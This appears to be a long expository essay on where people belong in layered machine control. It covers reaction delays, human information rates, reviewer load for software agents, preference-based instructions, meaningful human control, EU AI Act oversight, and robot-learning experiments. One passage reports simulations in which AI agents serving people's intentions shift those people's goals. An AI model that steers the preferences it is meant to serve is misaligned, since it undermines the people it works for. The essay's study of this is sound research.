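The delay would still let errors grow. Matni and colleagues calculate the smallest worst-case error for a controller that remembers all its own commands and knows exactly how the machine behaves. Their model runs in steps. In each step the error is multiplied by g, and a new disturbance of up to 1 unit can arrive. The controller's commands carry R bits per step and take effect T steps late:

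worst error = (1 + g + … + g^(T−1)) + g^T/(2^R − g)

The part in brackets comes from the delay, because even a perfect predictor cannot counteract a disturbance until its first response takes effect. The rest comes from the limited precision of the commands.

Suppose that an error doubles every 0.1 seconds and the delay is 0.2 seconds. Proportional correction fails because aT is about 1.4. With prediction, steps of 0.1 seconds and commands of 2 bits, the formula gives a worst error of 5 units, which rises to 23 units if the delay is 0.4 seconds. Prediction therefore removes the sharp limit on the delay, but the worst error grows rapidly as the delay increases. A robot that falls over at an error of 10 units would still fall at the longer delay.

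Predicting can also take time. To control acceleration, McRuer and Krendel's pilot had to respond to how fast the error was changing as well as to its size, and his delay rose from 0.14 to 0.43 seconds. Advance warning doesn't add this delay. If people can see a disturbance early enough to cancel the delay, as they can with a bend in the road, the bracketed part of the formula disappears.

### Ten bits a second

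The same formula works only if g is less than 2^R, so a controller also has to supply more than one bit for every doubling of the error. Controlling an error that doubles ten times a second takes more than 10 bits a second, whatever the delay.

People turn information into action at about ten bits a second, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. In typing, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but the way the finger moves to that key doesn't. The rate is roughly the same across very different tasks, and far below the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses take in.

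At ten bits per second, a person could choose one of about a thousand equally likely destinations in one second. In Albus's servo layer, the same rate would come to 0.03 bits per command, or about one yes-or-no decision for every 33 commands.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection to the figure of 10 bits a second by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. On their account, movement control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information a person handles. If they are right, we can't use the figure to work out how unstable a machine a skilled pilot could keep steady, and must rely on the delay limit alone. But 10 bits a second would still limit the deliberate part of the job, such as choosing a route or deciding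 whether a command is acceptable.

### Control through a signal delay

Distance adds to a person's own delay, so a machine that is easy to control from the next room can be impossible to control from far away. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator on Earth with a delay of 0.2 seconds would have a total delay of 2.8 seconds. Proportional correction would then fail for any error that doubled faster than about every two seconds.

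William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan found that people who operate a remote arm through a delay switch to making a move, waiting to see the result, and then moving again. This avoids overshooting, because each correction responds to an error that has stopped changing. However, it adds one full delay to the task for every move.

Move-and-wait works only if nothing moves during the wait. A robot that is losing its balance can't wait three seconds for its next command. When a task can wait, the operator can save time by having each command cover more of the work. Suppose that Brooks and Sheridan's arm is on the Moon, removing a nut that needs twelve half-turns. An operator on Earth who checks every half-turn spends about 31 seconds waiting. The wait falls to 2.6 seconds if one button starts the whole routine and the arm itself checks whether the nut is free.

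### The fast layers inside a person

Mountain bikers cross rough ground at speed, though the bumps arrive much too quickly for them to think about each one. Matni and colleagues use this case to show that the human body is itself a layered controller, so skilled control of fast things is consistent with the argument from speed.

In one account, a rider has a slow, accurate upper layer of control and a fast, rough lower one. The upper layer uses vision, which gives warning of the trail ahead. The lower layer uses reflexes to correct for bumps the rider has already hit. The commands from the two layers add up at the muscles.

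They find support for this in nerves. A nerve of a given thickness can contain many thin fibres, which carry detailed signals slowly, or a few thick ones, which carry rough signals fast. The optic nerve has about a million fibres with an average diameter of 0.64 micrometres. The vestibular nerve, which carries the sense of balance and helps keep the eyes steady when the head moves, has about 20,000, with an average diameter of 2.88 micrometres. This pattern fits their formula, because precision matters most when there is warning, and speed when there isn't.

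Matni and colleagues also describe a video-game experiment by Nakahira and colleagues. Players steered along a winding trail with a wheel, and a motor jolted the wheel to imitate bumps. Some runs had only bends, some had only bumps, and some had both. If the two layers work separately, the error in runs with both should be about the sum of the errors with bends alone and bumps alone. That sum and the measured error had a correlation of 0.57 and did not differ significantly.

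This is moderate support. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation, and a test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none. Another experiment added delays and coarser steering to the game, but its results are averages over only four players. The anatomy is probably stronger evidence that people have separate fast and slow layers.

So a person can run a fairly fast layer of a machine by using their own lower layers, such as their reflexes. This depends on how the person is connected to the machine. A rider feels a bump through the handlebars, and their reflexes can respond before they have thought about it. Someone who controls the same bicycle with a keyboard and a camera has to see it wobble first. Even with a good connection, the pilots' delays were about 0.07 to 0.4 seconds, so they were much too slow to replace a controller that has to respond within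 a few milliseconds. Riders' deliberate decisions are mostly about where to go, so they too give their instructions near the top of the stack.

### Too fast and too many

A software agent that edits files or sends messages may take several seconds over each step, and it can usually wait for an answer without causing a failure. A person can therefore check any single step but may not have time to check them all.

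Suppose that an agent proposes a command every 30 seconds, and that a reviewer needs 10 seconds to check one. A single agent takes up a third of the reviewer's time, three agents take up all of it, and thirty would need ten reviewers. In general, the number of reviewers needed is:

number of agents × time to check a command/time between commands

This assumes that reviewers stay equally careful all day, although people tire of repeated prompts.

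A designer needs different remedies for too many decisions and for decisions that come too fast. When there are too many, the designer can hire more reviewers, make the agents wait, or group the decisions so that one answer covers several. None of this helps when each decision comes too fast. Adding pilots doesn't shorten a pilot's 0.2-second delay, and an aircraft can't pause in mid-air to wait for a decision. The designer can only give the layer to a machine or change the vehicle so that its errors grow more slowly.

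A script can delete ten thousand files in a second, which is too many for a person to check one at a time and too fast to interrupt. A person can still read the script before it starts, so its speed only prevents them from intervening during the run. With a falling robot, however, nobody could have approved the right movements in advance, because nobody knew which way it would be pushed.

### Slow work doesn't have to go to people

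People are too slow to run some layers, but this does not show that they should run the others. A person could steer a slow delivery robot by hand all day, well within the delay limit, but the job would be tedious and waste their time. A program can also do slow work, as the delivery robot's top layer does.

Having enough time to make a decision doesn't make someone good at it, so putting people at the top is justified only if they can contribute something there that the machine can't.

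## Why people are asked for preferences rather than actions

People can tell a machine what they want. A navigation program can compare thousands of routes, but a map doesn't show whether a driver would pay three euros to save twelve minutes. The driver has to supply that information, and some ways of doing so leave the machine much more freedom than others.

### Seven kinds of instruction

The instructions in this table run roughly from those that leave the machine least to decide to those that leave it most:

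| Instruction | Driving example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Turn the wheel 5 degrees left now | How the steering motor moves, and everything after this moment |
| Setpoint | Hold 100 km/h | How much power or braking to use |
| Subgoal | Be in the exit lane before the next junction | When to change lanes, and into which gap |
| Plan | Take the ring road, leave at junction 9, park behind the station | Lanes, speeds and timing |
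| Limit | Never go above 110 km/h | Everything below 110, including where to go |
| Weight between two aims | A minute saved is worth 25 cents in tolls | The route, and the importance of any other aim |
| Ranking of outcomes | On time is best, ten minutes late is second, an hour late is worst | The route, and how much risk to take |

The order is rough because a limit can apply to any layer. A speed limit restricts the fast layers, while a limit on tolls restricts the route planner. Most trips also combine several kinds of instruction, such as a destination, a speed limit and a dislike of tolls.

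A weight is more precise than a ranking. Suppose a free road takes 40 minutes, and a toll road takes 28 minutes and costs 3 euros. The toll road saves 12 minutes, so each minute saved costs 25 cents. The car should take the free road for a driver who values a minute at 20 cents, and the toll road for one who values it at 30. It can use the same weight to choose between roads the driver has never seen.

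A ranking doesn't settle choices that involve risk. Suppose one route always gets the driver there ten minutes late, while another gets there on time nine times in ten and an hour late otherwise. The ranking in the table is consistent with either choice. The right one depends on how bad the driver considers ten minutes late compared with the other two outcomes. If on time scores 1 and an hour late scores 0, the risky route scores 0.9 on average, so the car should take it only if the driver scores ten minutes late below 0.9.

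### The argument for asking about outcomes

The argument for asking people about outcomes has five premises:

1. People know best which outcomes they want.
2. The machine knows better how to bring them about.
3. One instruction about outcomes covers many situations.
4. It stays valid longer than an instruction about actions.
5. It keeps a person responsible for what the machine does.

None of these premises is about speed, so the argument also applies to machines slow enough for a person to steer. It depends most on the claims about knowledge. If a machine already knew what people wanted, it wouldn't need to ask them, and if people knew better than the machine how to get it, they should choose the actions themselves.

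### Whether people know what they want

A designer could avoid asking by inferring preferences from behaviour. Programs that do this often use a formula called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that someone chooses option c depends on its value to them, U(c):

P(c) ∝ exp(β·U(c))

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they always choose the best.

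Suppose a driver takes the coast road on 73 per cent of trips and the motorway on the rest. The formula gives this figure when β times the difference in value is 1. The driver may care a lot about the coast and choose carelessly, or care a little and choose carefully, and we can't tell which from the record of trips. We can't even rule out a driver who dislikes the coast road and tends to pick the worse option, because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability the same. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a bias towards simpler explanations does not remove this kind of ambiguity (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024).

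Asking the driver helps only if the driver has an answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research in which people often form their preferences when someone asks for them. For example, people like a medical treatment better when a doctor describes its results as survival rates than as death rates, even though the numbers are equivalent. Their answers also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them.

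People also learn what they want from experience. A driver who ranks scenery first may change their mind after a winding road makes their child carsick. Making a choice can itself change a preference. People often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

This is a good objection to a vague question that the driver answers only once, such as a slider from "fast" to "scenic". It doesn't justify asking for actions instead, because a driver who can't decide whether they like the coast road won't know which way to turn at the junction either. It would be better to show the driver three actual routes with their times, tolls and bends, and let them change their answer halfway through the trip.

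Machines can also influence the preferences they are supposed to serve. Suppose a driver likes four routes equally, follows the navigation program's top suggestion half the time, and otherwise picks at random. The top route then gets 50 per cent of the trips plus a quarter of the remainder, or 62.5 per cent. A program that treats this record as evidence of a preference will keep the same route at the top. After a year, the driver may come to prefer it because it is familiar.

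Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this is a general danger. If a system's objective is to fulfil people's intentions, changing those intentions may be the easiest way to achieve it. In their simulations, AI agents greatly changed people's goals even when the agents' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on those people. The simulations are simple, and Mitelut and colleagues write that they are concerned with superhuman AI rather than self-driving cars. They suggest a fixed limit on how far a system may influence values. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers treat preferences as changing during use, and allow only influence that people would endorse on reflection.

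A person who gives actions is not safe from this either, since a program that suggests each turn can form habits too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more basic objection that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. They argue that people build preferences out of reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. A driver can say how much they would pay in tolls to save a minute, but may be unable and unwilling to say how many minutes saved would justify a given risk to a cyclist. They propose that designers instead aim for standards suited to a system's social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A driverless taxi might have to behave like a good taxi driver, who takes the route the passenger asks for but does not squeeze past a cyclist to save a minute.

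A passenger in such a taxi would still choose the destination and the toll. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that machines can learn numerical preferences for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one aim off against another. Their objection therefore doesn't challenge the first premise for routes and tolls, but it does rule out treating the passenger's ranking as the final authority on everything the car does.

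### Leaving the means to the machine

The philosopher Peter Railton and the computer scientist Joyce Chai think the main reason to leave the means to a machine is that people often can't specify them in advance. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), they point out that driverless taxis would be useless to the public if passengers had to list every action of the trip. People can instead give a goal and some constraints, and let the system find the means. Chai and Railton add that this gives people less control, which creates risks.

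The machine may also find a better way to reach a goal than a person would. Chai and Railton's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input. But in chess the rules define winning and any legal move is acceptable, whereas passengers care how a taxi drives. A passenger who says "Get me to the airport as fast as possible" hasn't specified whether the car may drive two metres behind the car in front.

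A goal never fully specifies how it should be achieved. Constraints, traffic law and the unwritten conventions of the road fill in much of the rest, but a passenger can't list every way of driving they would object to. Whether the lower layers satisfy their constraints is a separate problem.

Some preferences are about the fast, lower layers themselves, but people can still express them without controlling those layers directly. A passenger who hates hard braking can set a limit once, say 2 metres per second squared, and the car can apply it at every stop. From 50 km/h, the car would then need 48 metres to stop, compared with 12 metres at 8 metres per second squared. It would have to brake earlier and keep further back, and it would have to exceed the limit if a child ran out 20 metres ahead.

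This solution doesn't work for someone who wants to steer. Poole and Mackworth list semi-autonomous wheelchairs among the useful applications of AI, and they remind developers of the disability rights movement's dictum "Nothing about us without us". Suppose a wheelchair can drive itself through a doorway with fewer bumps than its user can. The user may agree that the chair is better at it and still want to steer. No setting can satisfy that wish, because the user wants to perform the action personally.

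Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. A wish to steer could be a short-term want, like wanting to try out a new car. For a wheelchair user, it could also be part of seeing themselves as someone who gets around without help. It is then a very high-level preference about a low-level action, and a designer who offers only a list of destinations ignores it.

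A wheelchair on level ground moves slowly enough for a person to steer, so the speed argument does not rule out letting the user steer. The designer can give the user the joystick and let the machine control the motors. The disability rights dictum also implies that users should help decide how much of the steering the chair does.

### One instruction for many situations

The instruction to go to room o109 stays the same for Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot wherever the walls are, but a recorded sequence of left and right turns would fail if somebody moved a wall.

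An instruction about outcomes also contains much less information than one about actions. Choosing one of four routes takes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Choosing left, right or straight ten times a second for a 30-minute trip means 18,000 choices. Each takes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for a total of at most about 28,500 bits. At ten bits a second, the estimated rate of deliberate human action, a person would need more than 47 minutes to supply that many bits.

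That figure is a maximum because a predictable choice carries less information. If the car goes straight 90 per cent of the time and turns left or right equally often for the rest, each choice carries about 0.57 bits, and the trip requires about 10,200 bits. A person could supply that in 17 minutes, but doing so would use more than half their capacity for the trip.

The machine still needs the remaining thousands of bits, which it gets from its map, its sensors and the rules its designers wrote. If it doesn't have that information, a short instruction is no longer enough. A farmer who wants to park beside a particular tree in an unmapped field may find it easier to steer there than to describe the place. The figure of 2 bits also assumes that someone has already narrowed the possible routes to four, so a driver who wants a fifth can't ask for it by choosing from the menu.

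An instruction that covers many situations will also cover some the person never thought of. For example, "avoid motorways" is sensible until a flood closes every other road. A badly chosen preference also does more damage than a bad steering command, because it affects every trip until somebody notices, rather than a fraction of a second of driving.

### How long an instruction lasts

A steering command is out of date within a second or so. A destination is usually good for a whole trip, and a dislike of motorways may last for years. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that people often keep a goal and change the actions they use to reach it. For example, a driver who meets a closed road still wants to get home but takes another route.

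Preferences change, both over a lifetime and within a day. Hunger makes people more impatient, and people who plan to wait for a larger reward often prefer the smaller, immediate one when the time comes. Suppose a driver asks on Sunday for the car to be ready at 6 on Monday to avoid the traffic, but at 6 wants to stay in bed. Both are real preferences of the same person, so distinguishing preferences from actions is not enough by itself to determine which one the car should serve.

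The premise still holds despite this objection, because it only compares two kinds of instruction. The driver's preference changed once overnight, while the right steering angle changes several times a second. Still, an outdated preference can be harder to spot than an outdated steering command, because the car keeps driving smoothly along a route nobody wants any more instead of visibly drifting. A designer can make preferences expire or have the car prompt the driver again when circumstances change, but the driver then has to answer more questions.

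### Responsibility and meaningful human control

The last premise is that a person who gives high-level instructions remains responsible for what the machine does. Philosophers discuss this as "meaningful human control", a term from the political debate on autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022) explains in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the purpose of such control is to avoid responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what happened.

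Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to people's relevant moral reasons, and to the facts that matter to those reasons, across a range of situations. Behaving well once isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave correct answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that slowed down for school signs but not for children would behave well outside most schools and still fail to track the driver's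 reason for slowing down.

Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This condition is not met if the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

Neither condition requires a person to act close to the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the time of a crash, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Similarly, someone can be responsible for an automated trip because of a choice they made before it began. This supports the premise that people can give high-level instructions and remain responsible.

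This support is limited, because the person whose reasons the system tracks may be a designer or a legislator rather than the user. Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't operate within the laws of war, to gain an advantage, has control of it in this sense and is to blame for the result.

### From distant reasons to immediate ones

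Traffic psychologists often use John Michon's division of driving into three tasks: strategic planning of the trip, tactical manoeuvring, and operational control of the steering and pedals. On a simple reading of this model, a person controls a car if it responds to them at any of these levels, so a passenger who chose the destination and then fell asleep would be in control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, think this standard is too weak. They write that such a person may be holding "very loose reins", with their plans carried out by processes they don't understand.

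Mecacci and Santoni de Sio replace the three levels with a continuous scale that orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. A driver's intention to steer right is at the immediate end. The plan to drive home is further away, followed by the wish to be rested for work and finally the laws and values of a society. Distant reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car only through more immediate ones. A signal delay doesn't change the order. If someone on Earth decides that a Mars rover should turn away from a crater, and it turns 14 minutes later, the decision is still an immediate reason.

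Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on "autopilot" after the car failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. The car would have obeyed the brake pedal, so it responded to the driver's immediate reasons. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car couldn't serve that intention because it didn't detect the lorry or recognise that he wasn't ready to act. As a result, it didn't slow down and stop at the roadside. They conclude that more automation can give people more control if it makes the machine respond better to their general intentions.

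They then suggest a rule engineers might use: the system should follow the most immediate reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy is driving home through thick fog. She dislikes the autopilot and wants to steer, so the car lets her. When she unknowingly heads for a wrecked car in her lane, her car swerves around it, because going straight would conflict with her plan to get home safely. The car would also have refused to let her steer if the law had banned manual driving.

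A second driver, John, reaches the same wreck and wants to drive on. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help the victims. The more distant reason here is a legal duty to rescue people, not one of John's own reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that their rule favours safety and social rules over individual freedom, that a different rule could give users more say, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow.

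The rule would also lead to different results for the wheelchair user, depending on how a designer classified the wish to steer. If the designer treated it as an immediate reason, the rule would override it whenever steering by hand made the user late. If the designer treated it as part of the user's idea of an independent life, it would be a more distant reason than the trip, and the chair should let the user steer even when that made them late.

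### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including ones for hiring, credit scoring and education. According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

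The article doesn't specify the layer at which the person should work. In the Act as adopted in 2024, its fourth paragraph requires that overseers be able, as appropriate, to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. A designer could provide some of these abilities for whole plans and some for single commands. Under the fifth paragraph, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Oversight of every high-risk system has to be possible during use, so a preference that someone sets once and never revisits would not be enough.

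These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that certain EU safety laws cover. Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of the Act's list of products, so Article 14 does not bind their makers directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for those vehicles.

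Regulators will also need a way to check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Regulators would need an experiment to find out whether people press a machine's stop button in time, because a checklist can only confirm that the machine has one.

### In charge in name only

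If the person can't press the button in time, they may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the technology and its makers.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how this could happen with partly automated cars. The manufacturer knows the car's limits, and perhaps its drivers' too, but makes drivers accept terms that make them fully responsible. The drivers know they are responsible, but they overestimate the car or their own ability to take back control. This fails the tracing condition because nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility.

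Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that organisations use the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safe, much as "greenwashing" makes products sound good for the environment. The law can encourage this, because some protections in the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Adding a person can therefore remove the protection even if that person changes nothing. Wilson and colleagues also cite Ben Green's argument that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

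A review of more than a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, suggests that human involvement doesn't reliably improve decisions. On average, combinations of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. This loss occurred when the AI was better than the person, while the combinations improved on both when it wasn't. This is a reason not to add a person to a job that the machine does better. It is weaker evidence about who should choose the goals, because goal-setting has no correct answer against which to score people and machines.

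Wilson and colleagues direct their criticism at systems that make decisions about people, where they think there is often no loop. They accept that the phrase "human in the loop" fits Sheridan's remotely controlled machines, in which a person sends commands and receives sensor readings. But such a loop doesn't give the person control over every layer. A passenger who chooses a destination is responsible for that choice. If the car crashes because its braking controller was badly designed, responsibility for the crash belongs with the people who designed, tested and sold the controller, because the passenger had no way to know about the fault or correct it.

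## Guiding robots at different levels

If people are most useful near the top of the hierarchy, a minute of their time should achieve more there than at lower levels. Robot builders would like this to be true, because a robot that learns from people can need thousands of their answers. A fair test would have the same people spend the same amount of time at two levels of one robot, answering the same kind of question at both. Experiments so far have come close to this test, but none has met all of its conditions.

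### From demonstrations to choices

In *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Le and colleagues (2018) let a learning program request help from an expert at two levels. According to Bougie and Ichise (2021), in *Hierarchical learning from human preferences and curiosity*, the program can request a demonstration of the right subgoal or movements, or just feedback on whether it chose the right subgoal. This can save work. For example, if a game character heads for a locked door before it has the key, the expert can correct the order of the subgoals and ignore how well the character walks.

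In *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues (2018) tried to use fewer human answers and robot trials by learning one measure of success from the person's perspective and another from the robot's.

Bougie and Ichise's program has the usual two layers, but its upper layer learns from people's choices instead of demonstrations. A person sees pictures of the current situation and two possible subgoals, then chooses the better subgoal, calls the two equally good, or declines to compare them. The program fits a score to each subgoal using the Boltzmann formula, which assumes that people are more likely to choose the subgoal with the higher score.

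The upper layer's reward is 70 per cent game score and 30 per cent predicted preference, so the program can override human advice that turns out badly. It predicts the score 500 times, each time with random parts of its network switched off, and requests human input only if the predictions vary too much. The lower layer gets no human help. It earns a reward for reaching the subgoal and a "curiosity" bonus for reaching situations it can't yet predict.

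Three friends and colleagues of the researchers answered the questions after practicing each task for an hour. They took an average of 1.6 seconds per answer, so the limit of 3,000 questions for an Atari game comes to 80 minutes. In an earlier method by Christiano and colleagues, people took 3 to 5 seconds each time they compared short clips of movement. Bougie and Ichise estimate that such methods need about twice as many answers, which would take 5 to 8 hours. For a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place a box, their program needed an average of 156 answers, or about four minutes' work.

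In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many traps and few rewards, the program scored 19,914, against 2,829 for a method that combined clip comparisons with demonstrations. The two programs differ in much more than the level of the questions. A program with a curiosity bonus and no human help scored 8,152, so the algorithm may explain a good part of the gap.

### One person at two levels

Bougie and Ichise also ran a small test that comes closer to the fair comparison. They showed one non-expert 500 situations from each of six games and asked two questions about each: what is the best action, and which of these two subgoals is better? The averages over the six games are:

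| | Best action | Better subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| The non-expert could not answer | 21% | 6% |
| The non-expert disagreed with an expert | 15% | 6% |

Both rows seem to favour the higher level, but the second is misleading because subgoals are easier to guess. A person guessing between two subgoals will match the expert half the time, compared with once in 18 tries for a person guessing among the 18 joystick moves in these games. If all the disagreements came from guessing, the person guessed on about 13 per cent of the subgoal questions and 16 per cent of the action questions, a small difference.

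The first row is better evidence, since the person was nearly four times as likely to have no answer about actions. But naming the best of many moves is harder than choosing between two pictures. The test would have isolated the effect of the level if the person had also chosen between two moves. The test also involved only one non-expert.

### When a program answers instead

In another test, Bougie and Ichise replaced the people with a program that preferred whichever subgoal it expected to lead to a higher game score:

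| Game | Score with human answers | Score with computed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pitfall | 1,288 | 611 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 19,914 | 13,125 |
| Private Eye | 68,874 | 46,601 |
| Seaquest | 17,143 | 14,286 |
| Gravitar | 3,100 | 2,947 |
| Solaris | 3,996 | 3,804 |

People made a large difference in the first three games and very little in the last two. Bougie and Ichise attribute the results in *Pitfall* and *Montezuma's Revenge* to rewards that come so late that a program struggles to estimate what a subgoal is worth. A person who sees a key and a locked door knows to get the key first. This supports having people guide the layer with the long horizon, at least while the machine has little experience of its own.

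Singh, Suttle and colleagues (2024) use no human feedback in *PIPER*, describing it as impractical to collect. Instead, as in DIPPER, a program labels the better of two recorded attempts. Since most early attempts never reach the goal, the program also relabels old attempts as if a place the robot did reach had been the goal. PIPER succeeded more than half the time in difficult simulated tasks where most other methods made no significant progress.

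That result concerns the algorithm and doesn't measure how much effort a person would need to give the same answers, or how often the person would be wrong. Computing the answers also requires someone to write a test for success in advance. It is easy to write a test for whether a box is on a target, but much harder to write one for whether a handover feels comfortable.

Tests with simulated people can also make a method seem to need less human feedback than it does. Zhang, Bansal and colleagues, in *A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance*, taught a robot arm to move its gripper to a marked area. In simulation, with a trained program as the teacher, their method needed about 1/62 of the feedback that the standard method used. On a real arm, with six human teachers, it needed between a quarter and a third. Part of this difference arises because the standard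 method received feedback at every step in simulation but at only half the steps on the real arm. After adjusting for that, their method still needed only about 1/31 of the feedback in simulation.

### Fewer questions at the same level

Zhang and colleagues saved the person effort while keeping them at the lower level of control, where they mark single movements as good or bad. The robot has two descriptions of its surroundings. It uses the first, a set of exact positions, to move. The second is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the gripper is to the left of the goal and whether it is holding the ball. The robot uses this list only to help decide when to ask the person for feedback.

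For each combination of facts g, the robot calculates:

priority(g) = average error in predicting the person's mark + c·√(2 ln N/N(g))

N is the number of marks so far, N(g) is the number for that combination, and c is a constant. When c is 1 and there are 100 marks in total, the second term is 0.43 for a combination with 50 marks and 2.15 for one with two. The robot asks only in the combinations with the highest priority. It therefore asks often when the ball first gets near the hoop, and soon stops asking about repeated movements through empty air.

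In the harder of the two real tasks, dropping a ball into a hoop, a robot that asked questions at 17 per cent of the steps learned better than one that asked at 50 per cent. Training took about half as long, and the six teachers rated it mentally easier, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 2.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra questions did harm because the work became laborious and people made mistakes.

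People also compared clips of movement. The robot cut its recordings wherever one of the facts changed and, when possible, showed people two clips that differed in only one fact. It learned people's priorities better this way than from clips cut at random.

However, an expert had to write the list of facts before the teachers started, and the savings don't include that time. Some of the human work therefore moved from giving many small answers to designing the list once.

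Xue, An and Yan also kept people at a low level in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, but changed how they took part. College students used a keyboard to help train a car in a driving simulator. In two older methods, PVP and RLIF, the student watched constantly and took over when they saw a reason to. In the new method, AGSA, a second program decided when to ask for help. The student said whether the request was justified, drove for a fixed number of steps, and then said whether this drive was better than their last one.

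The car received a penalty of 1 for whatever it did just before each request for help, and learned to avoid situations that led to those requests. It didn't copy the students' driving. The students often drove poorly, partly because the researchers added random delays to imitate remote control.

| | PVP | RLIF | AGSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that involved a person, out of 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 7,900 |
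| Successful test drives | 17% | 19% | 40% |
| Collisions and road departures in training (safety cost) | 64 | 63 | 51 |
| The same cost per test drive | 6.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Concentration needed, as students rated it out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 |

AGSA got more than twice the success with about 40 per cent of the human involvement. Reducing involvement wasn't enough by itself. A method that requested help when it predicted a failure used 9,400 steps, and its car never completed a test drive. AGSA's car was also no safer per drive than RLIF's, and failed more often than it succeeded. Each figure is an average of three runs.

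The students judged single moments and short stretches of steering, and none of them chose a destination or a route, although Xue and colleagues call their judgements high-level feedback. The results suggest that a designer can save a lot of human effort by asking at the right time and asking for judgements, even if the person still works at the level of steering. Experiments that move people up a level often make these two changes as well, so it is easy to attribute their effects to the higher level.

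### Preferences for every layer

A person can also guide several layers with one sentence. Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, built a robot that takes a request such as "hand me the screwdriver so that I can comfortably grab it" and passes it to a large language model. The model writes three things:

- a task plan, here to pick up the screwdriver and hand it over
- a short program for each step that scores how well a movement fits the request, for example whether the handle points towards the person
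- settings for the fast controller, such as its top speed and whether the robot may touch the person

The planner then looks for movements that are both possible and welcome. For each step t, Q is the estimated chance that the robot can physically do it, and F is the estimated chance that the person will approve. The planner multiplies all of them together. Thumm and colleagues illustrate the reason with three candidate plans of two steps each:

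| Plan | Q for each step | F for each step | Success only (Q × Q) | Sum of all four | Product of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 0.08 |

A robot that considers only success would choose A, which ignores the request. One that adds the scores would choose B, whose first step is impossible. One that multiplies them would choose C, the only plan that might both work and please the person. C still has only a 12 per cent chance of success, so a sensible robot might tell the person this before trying it.

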